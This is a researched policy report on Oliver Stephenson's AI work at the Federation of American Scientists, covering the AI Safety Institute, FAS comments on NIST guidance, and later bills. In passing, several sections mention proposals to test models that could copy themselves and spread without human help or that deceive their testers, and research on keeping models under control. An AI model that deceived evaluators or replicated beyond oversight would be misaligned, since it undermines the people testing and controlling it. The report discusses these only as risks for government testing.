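# Oliver Stephenson's work on US AI policy at the Federation of American Scientists

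## Who Oliver Stephenson is, and the government institute he inherited as a cause

Oliver Stephenson is a geophysicist who became an adviser on artificial intelligence policy in Washington. He was associate director for AI and emerging technology policy at the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), a nonpartisan policy organisation, from January 2025 or earlier until sometime in the first half of 2026. Much of what he and his team asked for there was based on the view that the US government should be able to test advanced AI systems itself rather than rely on the claims of the companies that build them. The Biden administration had set up a small office for that purpose in 2023, the US AI Safety Institute (AISI), but Congress had never passed a law to establish it. The earliest visible record of Stephenson's work at FAS dates from the weeks when a new president was deciding what to keep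 from the previous administration.

### From earthquake maps to Capitol Hill

Stephenson studied physics at Cambridge, then earthquakes at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech). His doctoral thesis, *Investigating the Earthquake Cycle on Multiple Temporal and Spatial Scales* (2023), combined satellite radar with computer simulations to track how stress builds up on faults and how earthquakes release it.

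One chapter used AI to detect earthquake damage from satellite radar, which, unlike cameras, works at night and through cloud. A radar satellite that passes twice over an intact building receives nearly the same echo both times, but the echo changes if the building collapses. Snow, crops and roadworks also change the echo, so a simple before-and-after comparison is unreliable. In *Deep Learning-based Damage Mapping with InSAR Coherence Time Series*, Stephenson and colleagues (2021) trained a neural network on a series of earlier passes to learn how much the echo from each spot normally changes, then treated unusually large changes after an earthquake as likely damage. The project began in a 2019 class that, according to Caltech, brought scientists together with AI specialists. NASA was later incorporating the method into its disaster response products, according to the American Geosciences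 Institute's *Oliver Stephenson Named 2022-2023 AGI Fisher Congressional Fellow*.

He moved into policy through the fellowship, which pays a geoscientist to spend a year on the staff of a member of Congress or a committee. The American Geosciences Institute's *William L. Fisher Congressional Geoscience Fellowship* lists him in the office of Senator Edward Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, for 2022–2023. Before he left Caltech, he had named the ways AI will shape society among his policy interests, along with climate change and natural hazards. His Federation of American Scientists author page, *Oliver Stephenson*, describes his work on Capitol Hill as covering AI, national security, civil rights and environmental sustainability.

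Stephenson held his post at FAS by the last week of January 2025, when TIME quoted him on DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose cheap and capable models had just caused American technology shares to fall. On 18 November 2025, Stephenson (2025) advertised on the social network Bluesky for a senior manager for AI safety and security policy to join his team. The Federation of American Scientists (2026) thanked him under his usual title in a January report on AI and global risk. His FAS author page described him as a former associate director by the time it listed an item dated 11 June 2026.

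The earliest item on that author page dates from 24 March 2025, so FAS's positions on AI from 2023 and 2024 predate his listed work and should not be attributed to him. Other people did that work, including Liam Alexander, then a policy associate, who was tracking AI provisions in congressional spending bills in November 2023, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Liam Alexander* page.

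Similar caution applies to the later texts. FAS submits comments to the government as an organisation, so a comment listed on Stephenson's page is linked to him but does not necessarily reflect his opinion in every sentence. On his Bluesky profile he states that the views there are his own, and press quotations are at least his own words. In the TIME interview he warned against reading too much into DeepSeek's low prices, since the company might be losing money each time it ran its models for customers. He doubted that the episode would reduce demand for Nvidia's chips, and he cautioned that the American rush to build data centres would bring a "huge number of negative externalities", including higher electricity bills and pressure on water supplies.

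### How FAS tries to reach officials

Scientists who had worked on the atomic bomb founded the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) in 1945, after the destruction of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Its work now extends well beyond nuclear weapons. *Associate Director, Science Policy*, an FAS job advertisement, describes that work as policy research and advocacy across science, technology and innovation. FAS cannot make rules or spend federal money, but it can present a well-developed idea to someone who can, when that person needs one.

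Its main tool is the policy memo, a short proposal aimed at a particular office. A good memo names the agency that should act, the legal power it would use, the rough cost and the first steps, so an official who likes the idea does not have to start from nothing. FAS publishes many of these memos through its Day One Project, and outside experts write a large share of them. Stephenson's hiring post described the work as spotting openings and "shaping proposals decision-makers can use". The job also involves regular contact with policymakers, briefings and workshops, and commentary for journalists, according to another FAS advertisement for AI policy staff.

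The public comment is a more formal route. A federal agency publishes a draft or a set of questions, sets a deadline, and accepts written replies from anyone. When the agency is writing a binding regulation, the law generally requires it to consider the replies and answer the significant ones. This requirement does not apply to most voluntary guidance, the kind of document that has mattered most in federal AI policy. A comment on guidance works if it persuades the staff drafting the text, or if enough other commenters ask for the same thing. When an agency makes a change that FAS requested, FAS's influence is hard to prove because many others may have requested the same change.

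### NIST and the AI Safety Institute

Much of this was directed at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the measurement and standards agency inside the US Commerce Department. NIST maintains reference measurements and writes technical standards. It is not a regulator in the ordinary sense, and companies mostly follow its standards because customers and courts treat them as good practice. In January 2023 it published the AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide for organisations that build or use AI. The Federation of American Scientists had commented during the drafting.

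On 30 October 2023 President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which told NIST, among many other things, to write guidelines on AI safety and testing. Two days later, as governments met in Britain for the first international summit on AI safety, the Commerce Department announced that it would create AISI at NIST. The case for it was that developers were releasing models whose abilities they had not fully mapped, and few people in the civilian government could check whether a model gave real help to, for example, someone trying to make a biological weapon.

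AISI operated for a little over a year under Biden. It brought more than 200 companies, universities and nonprofits, including FAS, into a research consortium. In August 2024 it signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to major new models before and after release. It then worked with its British counterpart to test OpenAI's o1 and an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet for skills relevant to biology, hacking and software development. It also wrote guidance and helped launch the network of public AI safety institutes that governments had promised at a second summit in South Korea. Companies cooperated voluntarily, and AISI could not compel them to hand over a model or stop a release if a test went badly.

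The institute also had a small budget. The federal spending package for 2024 allowed it up to $10 million, under one per cent of NIST's budget, while Britain had started its equivalent with £100 million. The argument about resources continued after the institute was renamed. A May 2026 report featured on the *Emerging Technology* page of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, estimated what AISI's successor would need.

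Money was the smaller part of the problem. Congress normally supports a programme in two steps. Authorization is a law that creates the programme, gives it duties and often sets a ceiling on what it may receive. Appropriation is a separate law, usually annual, that provides the money. Congress regularly authorizes sums that it never appropriates, and an agency can receive money for an activity that no law describes in detail. FAS was used to working on authorization. In one memo, copied on the Longterm Wiki, it urged Congress to authorize a foundation that could bring private expertise and charitable money to NIST's AI work.

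AISI received a small appropriation, but no statute authorized it. The Commerce Department had created it by its own decision, which the next secretary of commerce could undo. Bills to establish the institute in law went through committees in 2024, but none had passed when that Congress ended in January 2025. An authorizing statute would have fixed its duties, so that changing them required a vote in Congress, though Congress could still have underfunded the institute or an administration neglected it.

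Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The revocation removed the instruction behind much of AISI's work but did not close the institute, which the order had not created. Chatham House's *Trump, Stargate, DeepSeek* (2025) described the new administration's attitude to AI regulation that February as "comparatively brakes-off". The institute kept its original name until June.

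### What FAS had asked of the institute in 2024

FAS's position before Stephenson's listed work is clearest in its response to the first draft of NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024), known as AI 800-1, which AISI released on 26 July 2024. Foundation models are large AI models that developers can adapt to many tasks, and "dual-use" ones could also do serious damage if misused. The Center for AI Policy's *CAIP Comment on Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024) described the draft as voluntary best practices for keeping people from using such models to cause deliberate harm. The practices cover the first estimate of a model's dangers, security, testing, and the response when someone misuses the model after release.

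The Federation of American Scientists supported the draft, as did other commenters, including Stanford HAI in its *Stanford Response to US AISI RFC* (2024). FAS gave its strongest praise to AISI's account of what developers should document for each practice, which it considered more thorough than any comparable guidance. Written records let outsiders check later what a company knew when it made a decision. FAS also welcomed the recommendation that developers offer independent researchers a "safe harbor", a promise not to punish them for probing a model in good faith. It had separately proposed putting this protection into law.

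FAS also liked that AISI wanted developers to estimate a model's dangerous capabilities before building it. By the time training ends, the company has spent its money and a thief can copy the finished model. The draft took what FAS called a firm position on security: if a developer's safety case depends on keeping a model secret, it should build the model only once it has dealt adequately with the risk of theft, including theft by its own employees. FAS also credited the draft for being candid that once a company publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, it loses most of its ability to watch for misuse or intervene.

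FAS's first criticism was that AISI had not distinguished absolute from marginal risk in what it asked developers to measure. Absolute risk is the total misuse risk that a model poses in some setting, while marginal risk is the part it adds to what people could already do with existing tools. If a chatbot explains how to grow a dangerous bacterium, but any university library holds the same instructions, the marginal risk may be close to zero. FAS took the idea from work by Kapoor and colleagues on open models, and it matters for policy because it usually favours release. But if every developer compares its new model with the last one on the market, each increase looks small while the total risk keeps growing. Asking for both measures guards against this to some extent, but FAS did not say which should take priority when they conflict.

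FAS made a related point about "available affordances", the tools and access that a model has in use. A model that can only chat poses a different risk from the same model with a web browser and the ability to run code, so comparing models without their tools will mislead. FAS wanted qualitative study alongside test scores, and a wider range of people to help imagine misuse. It admitted that the results would be hard to use. As an example, it cited OpenAI, which had run an experiment on biological risk with human participants and then struggled to turn the numbers into a threshold for action.

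That difficulty carries over into the second criticism, about when to stop. In one place AISI advised developers to plan to "adjust deployment or development strategies" if misuse risk became unacceptable. In another, on theft, it told them to "adjust or halt further development". FAS wanted "halt" in both, arguing that a reader could take the softer wording as permission to carry on. The request had precedent. NIST's own 2023 framework said that development should cease in some cases of extreme risk, and leading AI companies had publicly promised at the South Korean summit not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below their own thresholds.

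FAS also asked that developers document how they would decide that a risk had become unmanageable, considering the severity and likelihood of the harm and whether any remedy was feasible. These factors are sensible, but they do not set a threshold, so a company determined to continue could consider all of them and still conclude that its risks were manageable.

Third, FAS asked for more detail on safety during development. AISI's appendix of example safeguards was fairly specific about security and detecting misuse but had little detail on how to train a safer model. FAS proposed adding repeated safety testing throughout development, instead of a single test at the end. It also proposed staged release, in which a developer widens access or raises capability step by step and reassesses the risk each time, so that an early mistake reaches fewer people. FAS closed by saying that voluntary guidance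 could not replace regulation.

AISI published a second draft, NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), on 15 January 2025. It now covered marginal risk, according to Digital Policy Alert's *National Institute of Standards and Technology opened consultation on updated guidelines*, and had new appendices on chemical and biological misuse and cyber misuse. FAS had asked for the draft to cover marginal risk, but so had others. SIIA, a software industry association, suggested a marginal risk framework for distinguishing open models from more controlled ones. IAPS, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, also raised FAS's point about affordances in its comment on the same draft as FAS. NIST (2025) credited "a variety of stakeholders" without naming any, so FAS seems to have been one of several groups whose comments AISI took into account.

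The Federal Register notice inviting comments on the second draft cited Executive Order 14110 as the reason for the document. The order was revoked five days after the draft appeared, but the comment period still ran until 15 March 2025. The first submission on Stephenson's author page, a set of recommendations for the new administration's AI plan, appeared nine days later.

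## The March 2025 recommendations to the White House and Congress

On 23 January 2025, three days after revoking Biden's AI order, President Trump signed Executive Order 14179. It made American dominance in AI the goal of US policy and directed the president's advisers to write an AI Action Plan. The White House then asked the public what the plan should contain.

The National Science Foundation's *Request for Information on the Development of an Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* (2025), published on 6 February on behalf of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), blamed Biden's order for "burdensome government requirements" and sought ideas for a plan that would avoid them. Its tone was not promising for anyone who wanted the government to test more AI models. But its list of possible topics included safety standards and the "explainability and assurance of AI model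 outputs", so a group that cared about safety could raise it within the scope of the request.

Each institution could send one response of up to 15 pages by 15 March. It had to include a statement allowing the government to reuse the contents "without attribution". NITRD, the federal office that collected the responses, reports 10,068 of them on its web page *Comments received in Response To Request for Information* (2025). With so many responses and no duty to credit any of them, it is very hard to trace a line in the eventual plan to one sender. Anthropic still said in July that many of the plan's recommendations reflected its own response, and the White House reprinted the remark in *Wide Acclaim for President Trump’s Visionary AI Action Plan* (2025).

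*Securing American AI Leadership*, the reply from the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), is the institutional submission listed on Stephenson's author page. FAS credited outside experts, companies and research institutions with helping to develop the proposals. The reply makes 22 recommendations, 16 of which condense a longer memo. The page limit left about two-thirds of a page for each, so some are thin.

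### The argument from trust

FAS started from the administration's own goal of keeping the United States ahead in AI. It argued that the country leads in inventing AI but gets the economic and strategic benefits only if hospitals, banks, agencies and ordinary firms use it, and that they will hesitate to use systems they do not trust. In FAS's words, "innovation alone is insufficient; without public trust, AI adoption will stall." Accidents and misuse damage trust, and so does opacity, because it is hard to rely on a system when nobody can explain its mistakes. On this reasoning, government work on testing models and tracking their failures would speed up adoption and help the country keep its lead.

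New America, another Washington think tank, made much the same case to OSTP. Both groups also reminded the White House that the first Trump administration had laid some of the foundations they wanted to keep. The approach was attractive because an official could accept it without worrying about catastrophic risk. It also changed FAS's message from 2024, when FAS had told AISI that voluntary guidance could not replace regulation. In March 2025 it proposed "limited, targeted government action" alongside work with companies, and most of its safety proposals were voluntary.

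The weakest step in FAS's argument is the one from trust to adoption, for which it gave no figures. Driverless taxis in California offer some support. In October 2023 a car run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, dragged a pedestrian whom another driver had knocked into its path. The state suspended Cruise's permits that month, and General Motors stopped funding the service a year later. The accident helped end a large AI business, but the damage came largely through a regulator, which accused Cruise of misrepresenting safety information. Passengers kept using driverless taxis, and Cruise's rival Waymo continued to expand.

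DeepSeek, the Chinese company Stephenson had discussed with TIME in January, fits the argument less well. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, told OSTP that DeepSeek's open approach had already made it a preferred choice for many developers in Africa, according to Just Security, a law and policy journal that compared the submissions. American officials had plenty of reasons to distrust DeepSeek, but people still used its model, which was capable and which developers could download and adapt. FAS's claim is more convincing in the narrower form it used when discussing explainability, that opacity inhibits adoption "particularly in safety-critical sectors". A hospital that buys a diagnostic tool has to answer to patients, insurers and courts, unlike a student who asks a chatbot for help with an essay.

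A second problem, which better evidence on adoption would not fix, is that some risks have little effect on sales. If a model gives someone real help designing a pathogen, the millions of people who use it to write emails will notice nothing, and the victims may never have been customers. Under the trust argument, a company has a reason to prevent this harm only if it becomes public and people blame AI for it. The company even has some reason to keep failures quiet, since an accident nobody hears about doesn't reduce trust.

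Besides trust, FAS appealed to national security, which was its main argument on dangerous capabilities and biological threats and requires no assumptions about customers. That seems the right choice, but FAS never said openly that it was making two arguments, or that they support different work. Trust is a good reason to study whether a benefits system treats applicants correctly, but a poor one to look for rare and catastrophic abilities that most users will never encounter.

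### Testing models and tracking failures

FAS devoted one paragraph to AISI, asking that the plan "prioritize AISI as a pillar of AI policy". It praised the institute for developing benchmarks, testing the security of models and setting standards with industry, and added that strong American testing would make foreign buyers more willing to use American models. FAS named no budget, staffing level or new duty. Asking the administration to keep the institute was perhaps ambitious enough when it might not have survived, but an administration could have kept the office, given it different work and still claimed to have done what FAS asked.

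FAS was more specific about an early-warning system for dangerous AI abilities. Developers already test their most advanced models for the ability to carry out cyberattacks, help with biological or chemical weapons, or copy themselves and spread without human help. Such abilities can appear unexpectedly, sometimes after release. Under the proposal, a developer that found one would report it confidentially to a single government agency. The White House could then direct the relevant agencies to form a working group with companies and outside experts to try to reduce the danger and look for defensive uses of the same ability. For instance, a model that is unusually good at finding security flaws in software can also help the software's owners patch them.

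The system would depend on companies voluntarily reporting troubling findings about their own products before release, when a delay would hurt them most. FAS proposed keeping the reports confidential, which would remove some of the risk to companies, but it did not say which agency would receive the reports or how serious a finding would have to be to warrant one.

Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed in June 2026, later addressed part of this problem in another way. It has national security agencies build classified tests of what models can do in cyberattacks. It asks participating developers to give the government up to 30 days with a model that crosses the threshold before they first release it to selected "trusted partners". In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), published after Stephenson had left, Mingyan Liu objected that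 the director of the National Security Agency both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. The order fixes one weakness in the 2025 proposal, because the government does its own testing instead of waiting for a company to report. But its tests cover cyber capabilities, while FAS had also wanted warnings about biological and chemical weapons and about models that replicate themselves.

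FAS asked for a separate biology testing programme run by the Department of Energy, the Department of Homeland Security and other agencies. The agencies would develop benchmarks for dangerous abilities in AI research tools, such as identifying mutations that help a virus evade a vaccine. The Department of Energy would host a "sandbox", a controlled setting for continuous tests, and the results would inform intelligence assessments. The focus on research tools matters because a specialised model trained on biological data may never receive the kind of testing that a popular chatbot does. FAS also hoped that the results would support "more nuanced, evidence-based regulations", one of the few places in the comment where it mentioned future regulation favourably.

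The incident reporting hub would deal with failures in AI systems already in use. FAS suggested NIST as a possible host and pointed to existing reporting systems in aviation, medicine and cybersecurity. In aviation, pilots report near misses partly because they expect protection when they do, and investigators can see patterns across many reports that no single airline would notice. FAS wanted the AI version to be voluntary and confidential too. Just Security reported that three think tanks, the Center for Data Innovation, the Center for a New American Security and Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, also proposed incident or vulnerability databases.

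In June 2026 the House Science Committee approved a bill requiring NIST to set up a voluntary programme to track flaws in AI systems, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). This would meet only part of FAS's March 2025 request, because a flaw is a weakness that someone might exploit, while an incident is a failure that has already happened. The FRONTIER Act, which members of both parties introduced in July, would go further than FAS had asked. It would require the largest developers to report serious safety incidents, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

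AISI, in the Commerce Department, would test models, two other departments would lead on biology, and an unnamed agency would collect early warnings. A developer whose model could help design a virus might have reason to talk to all of them. FAS did not say who would be in charge, and it is unclear how it expected the agencies to work together.

### Explaining models and protecting outside researchers

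FAS's most detailed proposal was for a National Initiative for AI Explainability. Testing shows how a model answers the questions testers ask, but it reveals much less about how the model will answer other questions. Researchers in "mechanistic interpretability" therefore try to work out the internal computations that produce a model's answers. FAS compared the initiative to the Human Genome Project, in which governments coordinated scientists across many institutions to map human DNA.

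The initiative would have five objectives:

- build models, datasets and tools that any researcher can use;
- develop standard measures of how explainable a system is;
- set "common tasks", shared problems on which research groups compete using the same data and scoring;
- study which explanations actually help different kinds of users;
- collect the available techniques in one place, with an account of where each works and where it fails.

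OSTP would coordinate. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) would lead research, drawing on an explainable AI programme it had run from 2017 to 2021. NIST would write the standards, the National Science Foundation would fund universities, and the Department of Energy would contribute computing power and its experience with large projects. Other agencies could join where they had expertise, as the National Institutes of Health might for medical AI. FAS wanted the White House to bring in the leading AI companies, whose cooperation would matter because outside researchers cannot examine a model's internals through a chat window.

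The comparison with the genome makes the proposal look a little better defined than it is. Geneticists knew what a finished sequence would look like and could measure how much of it they had, but there is no agreed test of whether an explanation of a large AI model is correct. An explanation that satisfies a user may not describe what the model computed. The second and third objectives are therefore the important ones, since common tasks could at least show whether one method works better than another. FAS did not specify those tasks or a budget, though it expected a "modest" public investment to attract much larger private sums.

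The request for legal protection was cheaper and easier to carry out. In 2024, more than 350 researchers had signed an open letter asking AI companies for the kind of safe harbor that FAS praised in AISI's guidance that year. In March 2025, FAS suggested that the White House budget office tell agencies to put safe-harbor terms in their contracts for generative AI. It also suggested that the Justice Department make clear that responsible testing does not violate the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking.

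The contract terms would apply only to companies that sell to the government, though these include most of the large American developers. Neither measure would give researchers access to unreleased models or pay for their work. The Federation of American Scientists' September 2026 memo *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* objected that safety claims still rested entirely on tests by developers or by outside testers the developers had chosen.

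FAS's remaining recommendations included automated laboratories to search for new materials, better datasets for the life sciences, research on detecting fake images and audio, and a visa for founders of AI companies with national security uses. It also asked for easier government purchasing of AI, a team of AI specialists at the health department, a federal centre to help states and cities use AI, and 100,000 more teaching graduates a year. On privacy, it proposed vetting data brokers before agencies buy from them, wider use of techniques that protect personal data during analysis, and common standards for sharing health records. It wanted to preserve the public inventory of how federal agencies use AI and to create an AI and computing laboratory at the Department of Energy. It also called for standard ways to measure and forecast AI's energy use, a subject related to Stephenson's earlier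 warning to TIME about electricity bills. The bills that the House committee approved in June 2026 included one directing NIST to improve measurements of data centres' energy and water use.

### What needed Congress

FAS adapted the early-warning system, the incident hub and the safe harbor from memos it had written for Congress, readdressing them to a president, who could act sooner. Trump could have launched the explainability initiative by executive order, told NIST to open a reporting hub and kept AISI running, all without a new law. But programmes created this way would have been as easy to undo as AISI, and large or lasting ones would also have needed money from Congress.

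FAS asked the White House to support legislation on two other institutions. One was the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), which started as a pilot in 2024 and gives researchers and students computing power, data and AI tools. FAS argued that universities had produced many of the field's breakthroughs but could no longer match large companies' computing budgets, and that without a public alternative, talented researchers would go elsewhere. It wanted Congress to authorize the full programme and the president to include it in his budget request.

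The other was the NIST Foundation from FAS's earlier memo, a nonprofit that could spend money more flexibly than a government office. It was modeled on a similar foundation for the Department of Energy. A government report on that idea had helped persuade Congress, so FAS suggested that Trump order NIST to write one as a first step. A foundation might speed up hiring and research, but it could also leave NIST's work partly dependent on donations from the companies whose products NIST studies. FAS did not address that conflict in its short summary of the idea.

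FAS asked the administration to treat AISI as a priority, pointing to the bipartisan support for the failed bills of 2024. The Commerce Department renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. On 25 June 2026, the House Science Committee unanimously approved a new bill by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, that would establish the center in law and rename it the Center for AI Security and Innovation.

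The committee had more trouble settling the funding. The bill would authorize $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032, but an authorization does not itself provide money. The appropriation for 2026 was up to $10 million. Roll Call reported that Obernolte called the figure in his own bill "insufficient" and proposed $100 million, then withdrew the amendment because nobody yet knew the right amount. He also withdrew a proposal to lift the bill's limit on how many technical experts the centre could hire.

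NAIRR did equally well that day. The committee voted 29–0 for another Obernolte bill, which would make it permanent. He defended the bill with an argument close to FAS's, warning that advanced research might otherwise happen only "behind closed doors" at large companies. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena 2026) reports that none of the 11 had reached the House floor by 17 September, and neither of Obernolte's two bills appears to have become law by early December 2026. The NIST Foundation seems to have made the least progress, since a bill to create it was not among those that Roll Call listed from the June meeting.

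### What the AI companies asked for

Several large companies also wanted to keep some version of AISI. Anthropic asked for it to be kept intact, with legal authority to test models for national security risks. OpenAI suggested "reimagining" it as part of a voluntary partnership that would give AI companies a single "front door" to the federal government, according to Just Security. The same office could do both jobs, but it would have to look for problems in companies' models while also making it easier for those companies to deal with the government. FAS's short paragraph put more weight on testing but did not rule out OpenAI's version.

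The companies focused much more than FAS did on the conditions they operate under. Anthropic wanted another 50 gigawatts of power for AI by 2027. OpenAI and Google wanted to protect their ability to train models on copyrighted material, and Google opposed disclosure rules that might expose trade secrets. FAS said nothing about copyright or controls on exporting advanced chips to China, which dominated many of the other responses.

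The recommendations differed most on state law. Google, OpenAI and the Business Roundtable, which represents chief executives, asked for federal preemption, meaning a national law that would override state rules on AI. They argued that companies could not easily comply with dozens of conflicting laws. FAS neither requested nor opposed preemption. Its only recommendation about the states was the centre to help them buy and use AI. The Center for Data Innovation warned that, without AISI's standards, states would write their own.

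A later draft bill by Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, would have established both CAISI and NAIRR in law. The draft, called the Great American AI Act, would also have overridden state AI laws for three years, according to the headline of Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). It would have authorized $100 million a year for CAISI, moved it out of NIST and put it in charge of transparency rules and independent audits, according to the Institute for Law & AI. These are much stronger powers than FAS had requested. But the override could also have displaced several state laws on AI developers, as DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) pointed out. Anyone who supported FAS's requests therefore had to decide whether to accept the override to get them.

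Transformer reported in *The strongest AI bills yet* that by early December 2026, Trahan had a revised version of the FRONTIER Act that would leave stronger state laws in place. The revised bill had not become law at that point.

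## Summer 2025: safety memos, a renamed institute and a verdict on the AI Action Plan

In June 2025, three months after sending its recommendations to the White House, FAS published six policy memos on AI safety. They came from a six-month, part-time fellowship that FAS ran with the Aspen Institute. The fellows were Maria Dooling, Kateryna Halstead, Jam Kraprayoon, Christopher Maximos, Joe O'Brien and Matteo Pistillo. In the introduction to the collection, *Policy Ideas for a Safer AI Future*, Stephenson, Langevin and Gerhardt (2025) argued that AI would reach its full potential only if it earned the public's trust, and that many officials wanted to act on AI safety but lacked the time, technical capacity and staff. Stephenson signed this introduction but none of the memos.

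Three of the memos were about particular users of AI. *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking*, by a fellow, proposed that the Defense Department test models before awarding contracts, keep testing them in use, and double a $10 million budget for the work. *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration* covered the systems that control nuclear weapons. It warned that AI errors, or too much trust in AI, could distort nuclear decisions, and called for tests with operators who were tired, distracted or under pressure. Stephenson had announced a talk on AI and nuclear command in April. *A Grant Program to Enhance State and Local Government AI Capacity* asked Congress for $55 million over three years to fund pilot projects in ten states.

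### Proposals for federal testing and research

*Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership* was the FAS memo closest to the organization's March proposal on explainability. The fellow who wrote it thanked Stephenson and three others for ideas and comments. Its main argument was about timing. AI companies thought it could take five to ten years to reliably understand what happens inside a model, while some forecasters expected models with human-level general abilities as early as 2027. If both were right, the government would have to choose between using powerful systems that nobody understood and falling behind.

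The money would come through the ordinary federal budget. The National Science and Technology Council, a White House body that coordinates research across agencies, would name interpretability a "strategic priority" in the next federal plan for AI research. The White House budget office would tell agencies to follow that plan, DARPA and the National Science Foundation would include the work in their budget requests, and Congress would decide how much to give them. The executive branch could take every step before that decision on its own, so the proposal would be easy to start but could easily go unfunded. With funding, the agencies could offer grants and prizes, or promise in advance to buy a tool if someone builds it. The author gave no total cost.

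The author also wanted agencies, including CAISI, to sign research agreements with AI companies and interpretability groups. Testers would attack a model to find weaknesses that matter for national security, and researchers would use interpretability tools to fix them. Finally, agencies buying AI for high-stakes work would favour models that are easier to interpret, counting opacity against a product when comparing options. This would require ranking models by how well people understand them, but the author admitted that such a ranking was hard to define and that standard measures might be premature. Until those measures exist, a vendor could gain an advantage with an explanation that only sounds good.

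*Accelerating R&D for Critical AI Assurance and Security Technologies* (Kraprayoon, 2025) covered a wider field, including tests for abilities that appear unexpectedly as models grow, protection of models and data centres against theft or sabotage, and interactions among many AI agents (models that can act on their own). Kraprayoon also gave a better reason for public spending than FAS's argument from trust. A company will fix a chatbot that serves customers badly, because it loses business otherwise. It has less reason to pay for basic research with no foreseeable product, or to prevent a failure caused jointly by several companies' agents, for which nobody is clearly liable.

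Kraprayoon proposed that DARPA and the National Science Foundation jointly lead a research consortium. The government would set the direction and pay for staff and administration. Universities would supply researchers, and AI companies would contribute engineers, computing credits and access to their models. In return, the companies would see the results early and keep full commercial rights to them, while the government could use them for its own purposes.

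A separate fellowship at the National Science Foundation would support doctoral students and postdocs, and hire other researchers for fixed terms to run small, fast grants. Kraprayoon put its cost at about $40 million a year, including the grants, but thought it could begin as a pilot for $5 million to $10 million. Agencies could also redirect 5 to 10 per cent of their existing AI research money to assurance and security. This work could then start without Congress, but it would leave less money for other AI research.

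The most ambitious memo, the Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*, proposed expanding CAISI into a "CAISI+" with 80 to 150 technical staff, still within the Commerce Department. The centre would cost $155 million to $275 million to set up and $67 million to $155 million a year to run, compared with $10 million a year for CAISI at the time. Congress would authorize it for five years and fund it through a separate budget line. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, would review it after three years.

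CAISI+ would test advanced models for dangerous abilities and for behaviour such as deception, fund research on keeping models under control, and warn the president in an emergency. Although it would be an office inside a measurement agency, its director would by law be the president's principal adviser on AI risks, and could submit threat assessments to the president's daily intelligence briefing and convene emergency meetings of senior national security officials.

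Some of the tests require a model's weights, so the centre would have to keep the weights on its own computers, and foreign governments would have a strong reason to steal them. The author wanted a small cluster of perhaps 128 to 512 advanced chips, cut off from outside networks and secure enough to withstand an attack by another state. Less sensitive tests could run at the Department of Energy's national laboratories. The author proposed that construction begin 12 to 18 months after the start and that the centre be fully operational by early 2027. That timetable looks optimistic, since the author cited security researchers who thought no existing data centre was secure enough.

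CAISI+ would still have no power to obtain a model that a company refused to share. The author suggested only that the White House study whether the government needed that power. IAPS's summary of the memo, *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*, proposed exempting companies' sensitive commercial information from freedom of information requests, which might make companies more willing to cooperate. The $100 million a year that Obernolte proposed and withdrew in 2026 was within the memo's range for running costs. The $20 million in his bill was less than a third of that range's minimum.

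### The safety institute becomes CAISI

The Commerce Department had announced CAISI's new name on 3 June, a week before the memos appeared. In the department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), Lutnick complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security" and promised that such standards would no longer limit innovators. He still wanted the department to evaluate fast-developing commercial systems and help American companies improve them, while keeping them secure.

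Lutnick's suspicion had some basis, even though AISI's guidance was voluntary. Companies can feel obliged to follow what NIST publishes, and FAS had wanted AISI to tell developers to halt work when risks became unacceptable.

CAISI stayed within NIST and kept much of AISI's practical work. It would still test models under voluntary agreements with developers, and it would lead the government's unclassified tests for national security risks. It would also write guidance on measuring and improving the security of models, as AISI had on preventing their misuse.

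The institute's purpose changed more than its methods. AISI had helped launch a network of government AI safety institutes. CAISI was instead to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments. It would look for back doors and foreign influence in rival countries' AI systems, and assess how widely people were adopting foreign models. It would also be the industry's main point of contact in the government, much like the "front door" that OpenAI had requested in March.

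The department told CAISI to focus on "demonstrable risks", such as those from cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. An official could read that phrase broadly, or use it to put off work on still-disputed dangers, such as models that deceive their testers. The fellow who proposed CAISI+ wanted tests for such deception.

Stephenson's opinion of the change is unclear. The CAISI+ memo mentioned the old name in passing and praised the institute's "rigorous model evaluations". In July, FAS wrote that CAISI could play an important role in responding to national security risks. Neither text contains an opinion on the new name or mission.

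### The AI Action Plan

The White House published the AI Action Plan on 23 July 2025. CSET's *Trump's Plan for AI* lists the plan's authors as Michael Kratsios, the director of OSTP; David Sacks, Trump's special adviser on AI and cryptocurrency; and Marco Rubio, acting as national security adviser. Much of the plan was about building and selling American AI, with fewer regulations, faster permits for data centres and more exports. But it also gave priority to interpretability, evaluations and biosecurity, according to AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025). Bullock (2025), in *Ten Highlights of the White House's AI Action Plan*, praised the section on testing frontier models for national security risks, but warned that the plan's value would depend on how agencies carried it out.

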